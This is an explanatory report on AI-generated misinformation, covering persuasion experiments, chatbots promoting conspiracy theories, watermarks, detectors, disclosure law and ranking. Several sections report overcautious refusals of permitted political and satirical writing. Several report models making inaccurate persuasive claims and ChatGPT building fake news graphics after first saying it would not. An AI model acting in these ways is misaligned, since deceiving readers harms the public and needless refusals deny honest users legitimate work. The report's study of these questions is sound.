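A conversation with a chatbot persuades people more than a single written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults took part in experiments with 19 models, most of which tried to change people's minds on political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 7 points for a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or about 4 points. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average, which supports the sceptics' doubts about personalisation.

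The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than any other strategy the researchers tried, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. But models that gave more information also made more mistakes. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

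Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations with this combination contained 22.1 checkable claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation. Across all conditions, conversations averaged 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about one per conversation.

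The errors seem to be a side effect of saying more. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. But this is weak evidence about whether lying persuades, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Newer AI models can be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and other human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose the issue, prepared beforehand and could earn £1,000 bonuses. After coaching, experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length, which suggests that the advantage comes from giving more information faster. AI was also nearly three times as effective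 as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

Most political opinions are neither true nor false, so these experiments don't show whether chatbots are as good at spreading falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. Another AI system fact-checked the theories and classed 91% as false. The table shows the change in belief on a 100-point scale in the first three experiments.

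| Version of GPT-4o | Model argues for the theory | Model argues against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it was on average no more persuasive when arguing against the theories than when promoting them. The standard safeguards made little difference, because the model agreed to promote the theories almost every time. Simply instructing it to be accurate removed about two thirds of its power to promote them but little of its power to argue against them. Even with that instruction, the model's arguments for the theories raised people's belief in them by 4.6 points, probably because true facts can still mislead when a model selects them to support one side. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost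 always refused to promote the theories.

Participants began at about 55 on the scale, which left room to move in either direction, and they had chosen a theory they were unsure about. Firm believers and firm sceptics would probably have moved less. Arguing against a theory also produced large changes more often than arguing for it. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points away from the theory, and 7% moved that far towards it.

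The new beliefs were easy to reverse. When the model told participants in the first experiment that it had misled them and corrected its false claims, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A propagandist, though, would not issue such a correction. In a test where participants wrote mock social media posts, talking them out of a theory greatly improved their posts, while talking them into one had little effect. A change in belief therefore doesn't always change what people would post.

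Chatbots can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories soon after an event, before there is much published evidence against the theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that this worked after the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and that the same participants were later less receptive to theories about the second attempt.

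### From a survey to a feed

Survey participants are paid to read what they are shown, but people on social media scroll past most posts and often see only a headline. Suppose an article persuades 19 of every 100 people who read it, as GPT-3's articles did, but only 10 of every 100 people who see the link read the article. It would then persuade about 2 of every 100 people who see the link. If the effect faded as much in a month as the effect of the chatbot conversations did, fewer than 1 in 100 would still be persuaded.

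Attention is an even bigger obstacle for chatbots. The conversations in the 2025 experiments lasted nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up such discussions outside a survey. If 100 people read a short message for every one who held a conversation, the message would change opinion about 70 times as much in total, despite its smaller effect per person.

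Most experiments show participants each falsehood only once, or several times in a single sitting. A campaign can repeat a claim for months, and readers may see friends endorse it, so a survey could underestimate the campaign's effect. But over those months, people may also come across rebuttals and competing stories. Surveys usually remove clues about the source, which can make a story seem more or less believable than it would in a feed.

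What people say they would share is a particularly poor guide to what they actually share. In the European experiment, respondents said they would share fake items 26% of the time, but they risked nothing by saying so and saw no reactions from friends. They also rated how real each item was just before deciding whether they would share it, which may have made them more careful than usual.

A typical survey of 1,000 adults would include only about three people like the supersharers who posted most of the fake news on Twitter in 2020, too few to learn anything about them. Even if AI wording made ordinary readers slightly more willing to share, total sharing might hardly change unless the wording also affected this small group. One share by a prominent person can matter more than a small change in the average reader's willingness to share. Valenzuela and Herasimenka recount that Gérard Araud,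 a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a fake AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in March 2026.

The surveys are more useful for comparing human and AI falsehoods than for predicting the effect of either. Respondents have to read what they are shown, which probably raises belief in both kinds, so the finding that they perform similarly will probably hold up better outside the survey than the 19-point effect.

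### Disbelief in true news

People can also wrongly reject something true. In the European experiment, readers rated 43% of the real items as mostly or completely unreal. They were better at recognising fake items as fake than real ones as real. Stefkovics and Gere cite a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay with the same result across many studies.

Because most news is true, readers may wrongly doubt true stories more often than they believe false ones. If one story in 100 is false and people judge stories as they did in this experiment, they believe the false one about a third of the time and doubt about 43 of the 99 true ones. Real newspapers have names and reputations, so readers surely doubt fewer true stories in ordinary life, but that number could fall a long way and still exceed the number of false stories they believe.

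Warnings about AI can make this worse. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people explainer videos about ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Afterwards, participants called more online news false but were no better at telling true from false. The researchers established this with signal detection analysis, which separates accuracy from general suspicion. A standard measure of accuracy is

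*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of false items that people call false, *F* is the share of true items that they call false, and *z* turns each share into a position on the normal curve. In the European experiment *H* was 66% and *F* was 43%, so *d*′ is 0.41 − (−0.18), or 0.59.

If a warning makes people more suspicious of everything and raises both *z* values by 0.25, they catch 75% of false items but also reject 53% of true ones, and *d*′ is still 0.59. If only one story in 100 is false, the warning makes them reject more than 100 additional true stories for each additional false one. A campaign that measured only belief in falsehoods would count the warning as a success and miss the increase in true stories rejected.

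Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, saw signs of the same suspicion at Pennsylvania State University. They asked 84 people to judge 18 stories each, half real and half faked by other participants using language models. The judges knew some stories were fake, and overall they tended to call stories fake. They caught about as many fakes as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was about 68% better at recognising real stories. The comparison favours GPT-4o, whose training data may have included the real events, while the judges could not look anything up.

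General distrust of AI content may not protect people from a particular misleading article. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 participants, in which a misleading AI-generated article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Warning them beforehand about AI as a source lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Debunking the article's content did reduce its influence, but only the two together removed it entirely. False AI content can also reduce trust, according to a review of 24 studies by Park and Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and Misinformation*.

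Widespread suspicion also increases the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. Suppose a politician always denies fake reports and denies true ones half the time. If voters think 1% of such reports are fake, a denial should raise their estimate that a particular report is fake to only 2%. If they think 30% are fake, the same denial should raise it to 46%. The politician gains as long as voters think AI fakes are common, even if nobody has ever made one about that politician.

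Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation in *The Liar's Dividend*. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about real political scandals and then saw a made-up response from the politician. These false claims won politicians more support than staying silent or apologising. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video, and they did not lower trust in the media generally. The experiments date from before convincing AI video was easy to make, so video evidence may now be easier to deny.

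## Labels, provenance marks and detectors

Readers who can't judge whether an article is true might still want to know whether AI wrote it. They can learn this from a visible label, such as "made with AI". A provenance mark is information attached to or hidden in content that records how it was made, and reading it requires software. Detectors classify text by its wording alone, so they don't need the writer's cooperation.

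A visible label is only as reliable as whoever adds it. Publishers who say they used AI are probably telling the truth, since few have a reason to claim it falsely. A missing label means little, because people who want to deceive rarely label their work. In Science Feedback's sample from October 2025, only about one in six misleading AI posts carried a label. Most labels also leave out how much the model did, so the same label could appear on a reporter's article that a model translated and on a story that a model invented.

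### Signed records

The best-known standard for attached records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera, editing program or AI system that follows the standard writes into each file a record of what made the file and what later edits changed. It also computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents that changes if they change, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key.

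If both checks succeed, the viewer knows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. If forgers copied a local television station's logo, viewers could use the signature to check whether a clip really came from the station. But the signature doesn't prove that the signer told the truth, and it doesn't cover captions added later, so a genuine photograph with an intact provenance record can still illustrate a false story.

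A missing provenance record is only weak evidence that a picture is fake. Most old photographs never had one, and many websites discard the record when they resize a picture. Suppose half of all pictures are fake, and 10% of the genuine ones and none of the fakes carry a record. The absence of a record then raises the chance that a picture is fake only from 50% to 53%.

Signed records are less useful for articles than for pictures and video. A news site can sign its pages, but people who copy a few paragraphs into a post usually don't copy the record.

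### Hidden watermarks

A watermark can stay with copied text because it is a statistical pattern in the words themselves. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the system divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before it picks each word. The division looks random but depends on the preceding text and can depend on a secret key. The system then makes green words slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but software with the key can reconstruct the divisions and count the green words. If green words are a share *γ* (gamma) of the vocabulary, and *G* of a text's *T* words are green, the test score is

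*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time the model picks a word. A 200-word article with 130 green words scores 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary articles of that length would contain as many. A 25-word post with 16 green words has almost the same proportion but scores only 1.4, and more than one in ten ordinary posts of that length would contain at least as many. Watermarks are therefore much easier to detect in articles than in headlines or short posts.

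Text watermarks work poorly where the model has little choice of words, as in quotations, names and sports results. Editing also weakens the watermark, so it may no longer be detectable in an article that a journalist has reworked from a model's draft. A positive result on a long text is strong evidence that a particular company's model wrote much of it, but a negative result doesn't rule out AI, because the text might come from a model without a watermark. Companies can add watermarks to the models they run themselves, but they have little control over open models once people have downloaded them.

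### Detectors of machine-written text

Developers usually build detectors by training a program on large collections of human and machine writing. Other detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since models tend to choose likely words. Both kinds produce a probability, which a writer accused of using AI cannot check against a signature or key.

Detectors have become much more accurate. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) cites tests from 2023 in which leading detectors were often less than 80% accurate. In Visokay and colleagues' study, the commercial version of Pangram wrongly flagged only two of the 20,100 older web pages, although the open version made far more mistakes.

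A detector with a low average error rate can still misjudge particular groups of writers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classed 61% of the essays as machine-written, though they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Most of the detectors were designed to rate predictable wording as more likely to be AI-generated, and people with a limited vocabulary write more predictably.

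Pangram's result suggests that newer detectors can avoid most of this bias. If, hypothetically, second-language writers had produced 1,000 of the 20,100 pages and both errors were among them, the error rate for those writers would be only 0.2%. But exam essays may be harder to classify than web pages. Second-language writers also have more reason to use a model for honest help with their English, so even a perfect detector would flag them more often than native speakers.

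### Why origin is a poor guide to falsehood

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 articles. Of these, 4,000 are AI-assisted, including 200 false ones, and people wrote the other 6,000 without AI, including 300 false ones. The platform's detector flags 90% of AI text and 2% of human text, whether the articles are true or false.

| | AI-assisted | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
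| Flagged | 3,600 | 120 | 3,720 |
| Flagged and false | 180 | 6 | 186 |
| Flagged and honest | 3,420 | 114 | 3,534 |
| False but not flagged | 20 | 294 | 314 |

If the platform removes every flagged article, it deletes 3,534 accurate articles and 186 false ones, a ratio of 19 to 1, and leaves 314 false articles up. Those 314 are 5% of the remaining 6,280 articles, which is the same share as before the removal and the share expected if the platform had deleted 3,720 articles at random.

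Even a perfect detector wouldn't solve this problem. It would remove all 4,000 AI-assisted articles, including 3,800 accurate ones, and 5% of the remaining articles would still be false. AI-assisted and human-written articles in this example are equally likely to be false, so identifying how an article was written doesn't help determine whether it is true.

Knowing whether AI helped write an article is more useful where AI-assisted articles are false more often. If 800 of the 4,000 AI-assisted articles were false, removing the flagged ones would cut the share of false articles from 11% to 6%, but it would still remove about four accurate articles for every false one. A platform with a fact-checking team could instead have it read flagged articles first. About 20 in every 100 flagged articles would be false, compared with 11 in every 100 chosen at random.

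### Detectors aimed at false content

Some researchers have tried to detect fake news directly. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) write in *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* that "solely detecting LLM-generated text has become inadequate" because so many people now write news with models. They built a detector, LIFE, to separate false articles from true ones even when a model wrote both.

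LIFE relies on the finding that a language model instructed to produce fake news assigned higher probabilities to the words of existing fake articles than to the words of real ones. The difference was statistically significant in 55% of the 4,084 pairs of articles in the largest comparison, and in 72% when the researchers used only the most important sentences.

To find those sentences, LIFE first has a small language model estimate the probability *P* that the article is fake. It then removes one sentence at a time and measures the change in the log-odds,

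ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

If *P* is 80% with a sentence and 60% without it, removing the sentence lowers the log-odds from 1.39 to 0.41, which is a large change. LIFE keeps up to ten sentences with the largest changes and passes the probability of each word in them to another program, which classifies the article as real or fake.

| Test collection | Written by | Articles | LIFE's accuracy | Next best detector |
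|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact++ | GPT-3.5 | 229 | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| GossipCop++ | GPT-3.5 | 8,253 | 93.7% | 90.8% |
| VLFPN | People and GPT-4 | 775 | 89.0% | 87.9% |

The researchers trained LIFE on four fifths of each collection and tested it on the rest. PolitiFact++ has only about 46 test articles, so LIFE's lead of 1.7 percentage points amounts to less than one article. The GossipCop++ result is more reliable because the lead of 2.9 points amounts to 48 of about 1,650 test articles.

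A detector like this would do far better on the 10,000 articles, of which 500 are false, than one that looks for AI. If it were right about 93.7% of both true and false articles, it would catch about 470 false ones and wrongly flag about 600 true ones. About 44% of its flags would be correct, compared with 5% for the AI detector. But if only 1% of the articles were false, 13% of its flags would be correct. Automatic removal would then be hard to justify, although the flags would still help fact-checkers decide what to read.

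Accuracy would probably be lower in practice. LIFE looks for patterns of wording typical of fake news and does not check articles against outside evidence, so it is unlikely to catch an accurate report in which somebody has changed one number. The largest collection consists mostly of celebrity stories, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Wang and colleagues also tested LIFE on articles by three other models and got accuracies of 92% to 95%, but those models were older or weaker than GPT-3.5, and the articles came from the same celebrity collection.

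People are bad at recognising false news without help. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) asked ten people to judge whether news items were factual. They recognised 40.7% of the false items that people had written, 38.4% of such items after ChatGPT had paraphrased them, and 24.2% after it had rewritten them to be more convincing. They recognised only 9.6% of the false items produced when ChatGPT was asked for ordinary news and made up the details without being told to. The test seems to have included only false items, so it measures how readily people accept what they read, not how well they tell true from false. But the low figure for invented details is plausible, because a wrong date or a made-up quotation looks the same as a correct one.

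### What labels do to belief

Labelling true news as AI-generated can make people believe it less. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2024. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

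Whom the labels harm matters more than the size of their effect. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 AI-assisted articles are false, one person reads each article, and a label stops 3 in every 100 readers from believing what they read. The labels would stop 6 people from believing something false and 114 from believing something true.

Altay and Gilardi found that people distrusted the labelled headlines because they assumed AI had written the whole article without supervision. More specific wording, such as "translated with AI and checked by an editor", might therefore do less harm to honest publishers. Readers would also learn whether anyone had checked the article, which is relevant to its accuracy.

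Labels could also make unlabelled falsehoods more credible, if readers assume that anything without a label is fine. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found such an effect in 2020 with labels that marked some headlines as false. Without any labels, people considered sharing about 30% of the false headlines. When some false headlines had labels, the figure fell to 16% for the labelled ones but rose to 36% for the unlabelled ones. Wu and colleagues cite a smaller 2023 study of labels modelled on food labels, in which unlabelled misinformation gained no credibility.

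The results may differ because readers inferred different things from the labels. When some headlines are labelled "false", readers may assume that somebody is checking them all and that the unlabelled ones have passed. When some articles are labelled as AI-generated, readers may assume only that people wrote the rest, which would make an unlabelled false article more believable if readers trust people more than models. Neither experiment tested AI labels, so it is uncertain whether they have this effect. If they do, publishers who hide their use of AI would benefit most.

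### When creators disclose

Wu and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when creators disclose that they used AI and when a platform should require them to. Each creator on a platform such as YouTube produces one item. Human work has quality 1 and costs *c* to make. AI work has quality *v* and costs *δc*, where *δ* (delta) is between 0 and 1. The platform keeps a share *r* of the income and correctly identifies AI work with probability *β* (beta).

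Audiences value work they know to be AI-made at only a fraction *f* of its quality. The fraction varies evenly from 0 to 1 across creators, because some audiences dislike AI more than others. When the platform catches a creator hiding AI use, the audience's valuation falls by a further factor *k*, and the platform imposes a penalty *p*. If the platform requires disclosure, the creator's three options earn

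- without AI: 1 − *r* − *c*
- with AI, disclosed: (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc*
- with AI, hidden: (1 − *r*)[*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc*

Wu and colleagues set *k* at 0.8, *β* at 0.6, *r* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.5 for their diagrams. Suppose also that AI work is as good as human work (*v* = 1) and costs half as much (*δ* = 0.5), and that there is no penalty. The 23% of creators with *f* above 0.77 then disclose their use of AI, because their audiences hardly mind. The 26% with *f* between 0.51 and 0.77 use AI and hide it, and the rest do the work themselves.

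A penalty of 0.11, about a ninth of what a piece of human work earns, is enough to stop all creators from hiding their use of AI. Some of those who hid it start disclosing it and the others stop using AI, which leaves 36% of creators using AI openly and 64% not using it.

If the platform instead required no disclosure and labeled only the AI work it detected, 60% of creators would use AI, with the same numbers as before. Compared with that policy, the disclosure rule raises the platform's income by about 5% and lowers creators' profits by about 11%. The platform gains because creators whose audiences dislike AI go back to doing the work themselves, and those creators, not the platform, pay the extra cost.

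The disclosure rule stops being worthwhile for the platform when AI becomes much better than people. If *v* is 2, every creator uses AI and the platform's best penalty is zero. Requiring disclosure then costs the platform about 7% of its income, because labels put audiences off good work. In the model, mandatory disclosure is worthwhile only when both the quality of AI work and the savings from it are moderate. The rule lowers creators' total profits in every case. It can also lower the average quality of what creators publish if AI work is better than human work but some creators still work without AI.

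The model doesn't distinguish between true and false content, and it defines quality as whatever attracts an audience. It also assumes that creators whose human work the platform mistakes for AI can appeal without losing anything, which leaves out much of the harm to second-language writers. But it does suggest that a propagandist with a disposable website would ignore a disclosure rule. Such a propagandist has no reputation to lose, so *k* is 1, and probably expects no penalty, so *p* is 0, which means they never do worse by hiding AI use than by disclosing it. Labels would come mainly from publishers with a reputation to protect, whose articles are less likely to be false.

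### The law in December 2026

The European Union, China and California all require some form of disclosure, but they differ on who must provide it and whether the rules cover text.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026, with extra time for some hidden marks | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-written text | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
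| Hidden marks | Required of AI companies | Required of AI companies | Required of large AI companies |
| Visible labels | Required for deepfakes and unreviewed text on public matters | Required where content could mislead the public | Companies must offer them as an option |
| Edited text | Exempt after human review | No general exemption | Not covered |
| Satire and art | A less intrusive label | No general exemption | No visible label required |

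The European disclosure rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act. A law amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but it did not change the substance of the disclosure duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The only disclosure duty it delayed was the one to add hidden marks. AI systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add them, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). That deadline has just passed, so it is too early to know how well companies are complying.

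Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, companies that provide generative models must mark their output in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. They don't have to mark the results of standard editing, such as corrected grammar. Under a voluntary code of practice from June 2026, companies should use several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Using several layers makes sense because an attached record can get lost and a watermark works poorly on short texts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* also includes an optional icon for visible labels.

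People and organisations that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes, which are realistic AI images, audio or video that could pass as authentic. They must do the same for AI-written or AI-altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest, including politics, health and the decisions of a town council. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that these rules do not cover private individuals who post a deepfake in their own time.

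Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the European Commission's July guidelines (2026), the reviewer must know the subject and check the facts, so correcting the spelling isn't enough. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them. The exemption no longer applies if anyone uses AI to change the substance after the review.

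This exemption largely avoids treating AI-written text as false, because it depends on whether someone checked the article, which is a better guide to accuracy than whether a model wrote it. A volunteer newsletter that uses a model to write up council meetings can publish without a label if someone who knows the subject checks each article. A content farm can't use the exemption without paying for the human review that makes honest articles expensive.

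The maker of an evidently satirical or artistic deepfake must still disclose it, but can use a less intrusive label that doesn't spoil the work. The guidelines give the example of a humorous picture that criticises a politician's decisions. The joke must be obvious to the audience, and a deepfake that is partly informative and partly creative needs the ordinary label. The guidelines apply this lighter rule to images, audio and video, so a satirist who publishes machine-written text about politics may need either a reviewer or an ordinary label.

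Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A content farm with a turnover of €100,000 would therefore risk at most €3,000. An anonymous site run from outside Europe might never pay, because the authorities would first have to find its owner.

China's rules are broader. In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued measures that require AI services to add visible labels to text, images, audio and video that could confuse or mislead the public, and to put hidden marks in the files. Platforms must look for these marks and tell users whether a post is AI-generated, probably AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated. A post without a mark falls into the last category if the platform detects signs of AI, so a detector's mistake can put a warning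 on an honest writer's post.

A user in China can ask an AI service for a copy of its output without a visible label. The service must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months. This option helps artists and editors, but the record could help the authorities identify someone who publishes political satire.

The disclosure duties in California's law cover only images, video and audio, not machine-written articles, as the National Law Review notes. The law applies to AI services with more than one million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark in their output, offer users a visible label and provide a free tool that detects the marks, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Since users can decline the visible label, satirists and artists don't need an exemption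 from it.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the hidden mark must be as hard to remove as is technically feasible, and the penalty is $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. A company that left a single violation uncorrected for a year would owe about $1.8 million. That is a stronger incentive than the European fine for a small publisher, but it applies to the companies that run the models, not to the people who use them to publish falsehoods.

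From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California will have to let users inspect the provenance data in a post. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1* also forbids them from knowingly removing data that follows a widely adopted standard, where keeping it is technically feasible. More pictures should then keep their signed records after being uploaded. The law will apply to camera makers from 2028. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, new cameras and phones will have to include a hidden mark in their pictures by default. As more genuine photographs carry these marks, a missing mark will be stronger evidence that a picture is fake. If 90% of genuine new photographs had a mark and no fakes did, a missing mark would raise the probability that a picture was fake from 50% to 91%.

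## Model refusals, ranking, advertising money and corrections

Labels, provenance marks and detectors show at most how someone made an article. Other measures target false claims, deceptive conduct or the money that false articles earn, so in principle they can work without affecting honest AI-assisted writing. AI companies can train their models to refuse deceptive requests. Platforms and search engines can rank unreliable sites lower or stop paying them, and almost anyone can publish a correction.

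### What chatbots refuse to make

In a test published in August 2026, the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI to make news items that seemed to come from real outlets. Most were supposed to look like posts by Tagesschau, Germany's main television news programme. The eight false claims included the resignation of Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Russian declaration of war and election fraud (Schäfer, *Fake News*).

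Three of the four chatbots complied, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*. ChatGPT made most of the fakes immediately, and its results were the most convincing. In one case it wrote that it couldn't present an unsupported claim under a real news brand, but then did so. Gemini's fakes contained visible errors. Copilot added a small "AI-Generated" label to its pictures. Meta AI made only one picture and left out the false claim. CORRECTIV warns that other requests or outlets could give different results, so the test does not rank the models.

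ChatGPT would imitate Tagesschau, the newspaper Bild and CORRECTIV itself, but not the New York Times or the BBC. A fake Tagesschau report about an attack on a Berlin parade, apparently made with ChatGPT, had circulated on four platforms in July. OpenAI did not explain why ChatGPT treated the news brands differently. The difference suggests that companies can protect particular brands if they choose to. Doing so would do little harm to satirists and novelists, who can invent a broadcaster.

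Two other studies give refusal rates for text. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a simulated social network in which a model had to write the first post for each of 540 made-up claims. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models for replies that dodge a claim, for example by attacking the person who made it.

| Model | Refused to post a made-up claim | Refused to write a manipulative reply |
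|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.4% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus | 0.6% (version 5) | 47.3% (version 4.7) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | Not tested |
| Six open Qwen and Llama models | 0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | Not tested | 0.1% |

GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the requests for manipulation but none of the requests for posts about false claims. Kanke found that the wording of a request affected refusals far more than the truth of the claim did.

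A model can refuse to spread a falsehood only if it can identify it as false. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, but those theories were already in circulation. *KI-Modelle widersprechen Wahlmythen* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports a study by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, in which chatbots rejected well-known election myths but often got details wrong. Image generators still made convincing election fakes. Fake news usually consists of new claims, and a model's training data can't establish whether, for example, a mayor resigned yesterday.

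Refusals probably stop some casual users, but a propagandist can try another company's model or, as Musser's calculations on monitoring suggest, switch to an open one. If one model refuses half of deceptive requests and another refuses almost none, the first model's refusals mainly change which model the propagandist uses.

### What refusals cost honest users

A satirist, a novelist and a forger may all ask a model for a news report about a chancellor's resignation. Researchers also need false articles, since much of what they know about how people and recommenders respond to false news comes from studies that used model-written articles. People who intend to deceive have more reason than honest users to keep trying after a refusal. Even without repeat attempts, refusals can affect more honest users than deceivers. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests for news-style text are meant to deceive, a model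 that refuses 50% of those and only 2% of the rest turns down 500 deceptive requests and 1,980 honest ones.

Refusals can suppress opinions as well as falsehoods. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. The requests came from an Australian internet address, so the local laws of the countries concerned did not apply, but Gemini 3 Pro still cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it declined to write a flyer about the Thai king.

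Some models responded that they had a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote flyers against Donald Trump or King Charles. The Oversight Board used few prompts and could not determine why refusal rates differed. But refusals may reduce the diversity of viewpoints more under restrictive governments, where people have few other ways to publish criticism.

In early 2024, researchers at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, asked chatbots for statements that were controversial but not meant to harm anyone. According to an extract on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, most refused more than 40% of the requests, and they were often willing to argue only one side of an issue. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) reports signs that some models had become less restrictive by April 2025.

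### Ranking with limits

Platforms can also reduce the reach of false articles without removing them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) notes that most recommenders rank items mainly by expected engagement.

Ranking posts by expected engagement can favour unreliable accounts, because people engage with them a great deal. In October 2025, Science Feedback compared accounts' interactions per post per 1,000 followers. Low-credibility accounts got about 11 times as many as high-credibility ones on YouTube, 10 times on X, 9 times on Facebook and twice as many on TikTok. On X the ratio had been about 4 in the first wave of measurement. These ratios don't separate the effect of ranking from that of followers' preferences, but such ranking will tend to widen the difference.

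A platform can instead maximise relevance within limits. If *s*ᵢ is the score of item *i*, *x*ᵢ is 1 if the platform shows the item and 0 if it doesn't, and *u*ᵢ is 1 if the source is unreliable and 0 otherwise, the task is to

maximise Σ *s*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

subject to

- Σ *x*ᵢ = *k* (the feed has *k* places)
- at least *m* different sources among the items shown
- Σ *u*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≤ *b* (at most *b* items from unreliable sources)

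Suppose a feed has five places and there are ten articles to choose from. All the details are invented.

| Article | Source | Reliable? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Site U | No | 0.95 |
| 2 | Site U | No | 0.90 |
| 3 | Newspaper A | Yes | 0.85 |
| 4 | Newspaper A | Yes | 0.80 |
| 5 | Site V | No | 0.75 |
| 6 | Newspaper A | Yes | 0.70 |
| 7 | Newspaper B | Yes | 0.60 |
| 8 | Newspaper B | Yes | 0.50 |
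| 9 | Newsletter C, new and run by volunteers | Yes | 0.45 |
| 10 | Broadcaster D | Yes | 0.40 |

The best feed depends on which limits apply.

| Rule | Articles shown | Total score | Sources | Unreliable articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.25 | 3 | 3 |
| At least four sources | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | 4.05 | 4 | 3 |
| At most one unreliable article | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 3.90 | 3 | 1 |
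| Both limits | 1, 3, 4, 7, 9 | 3.65 | 4 | 1 |

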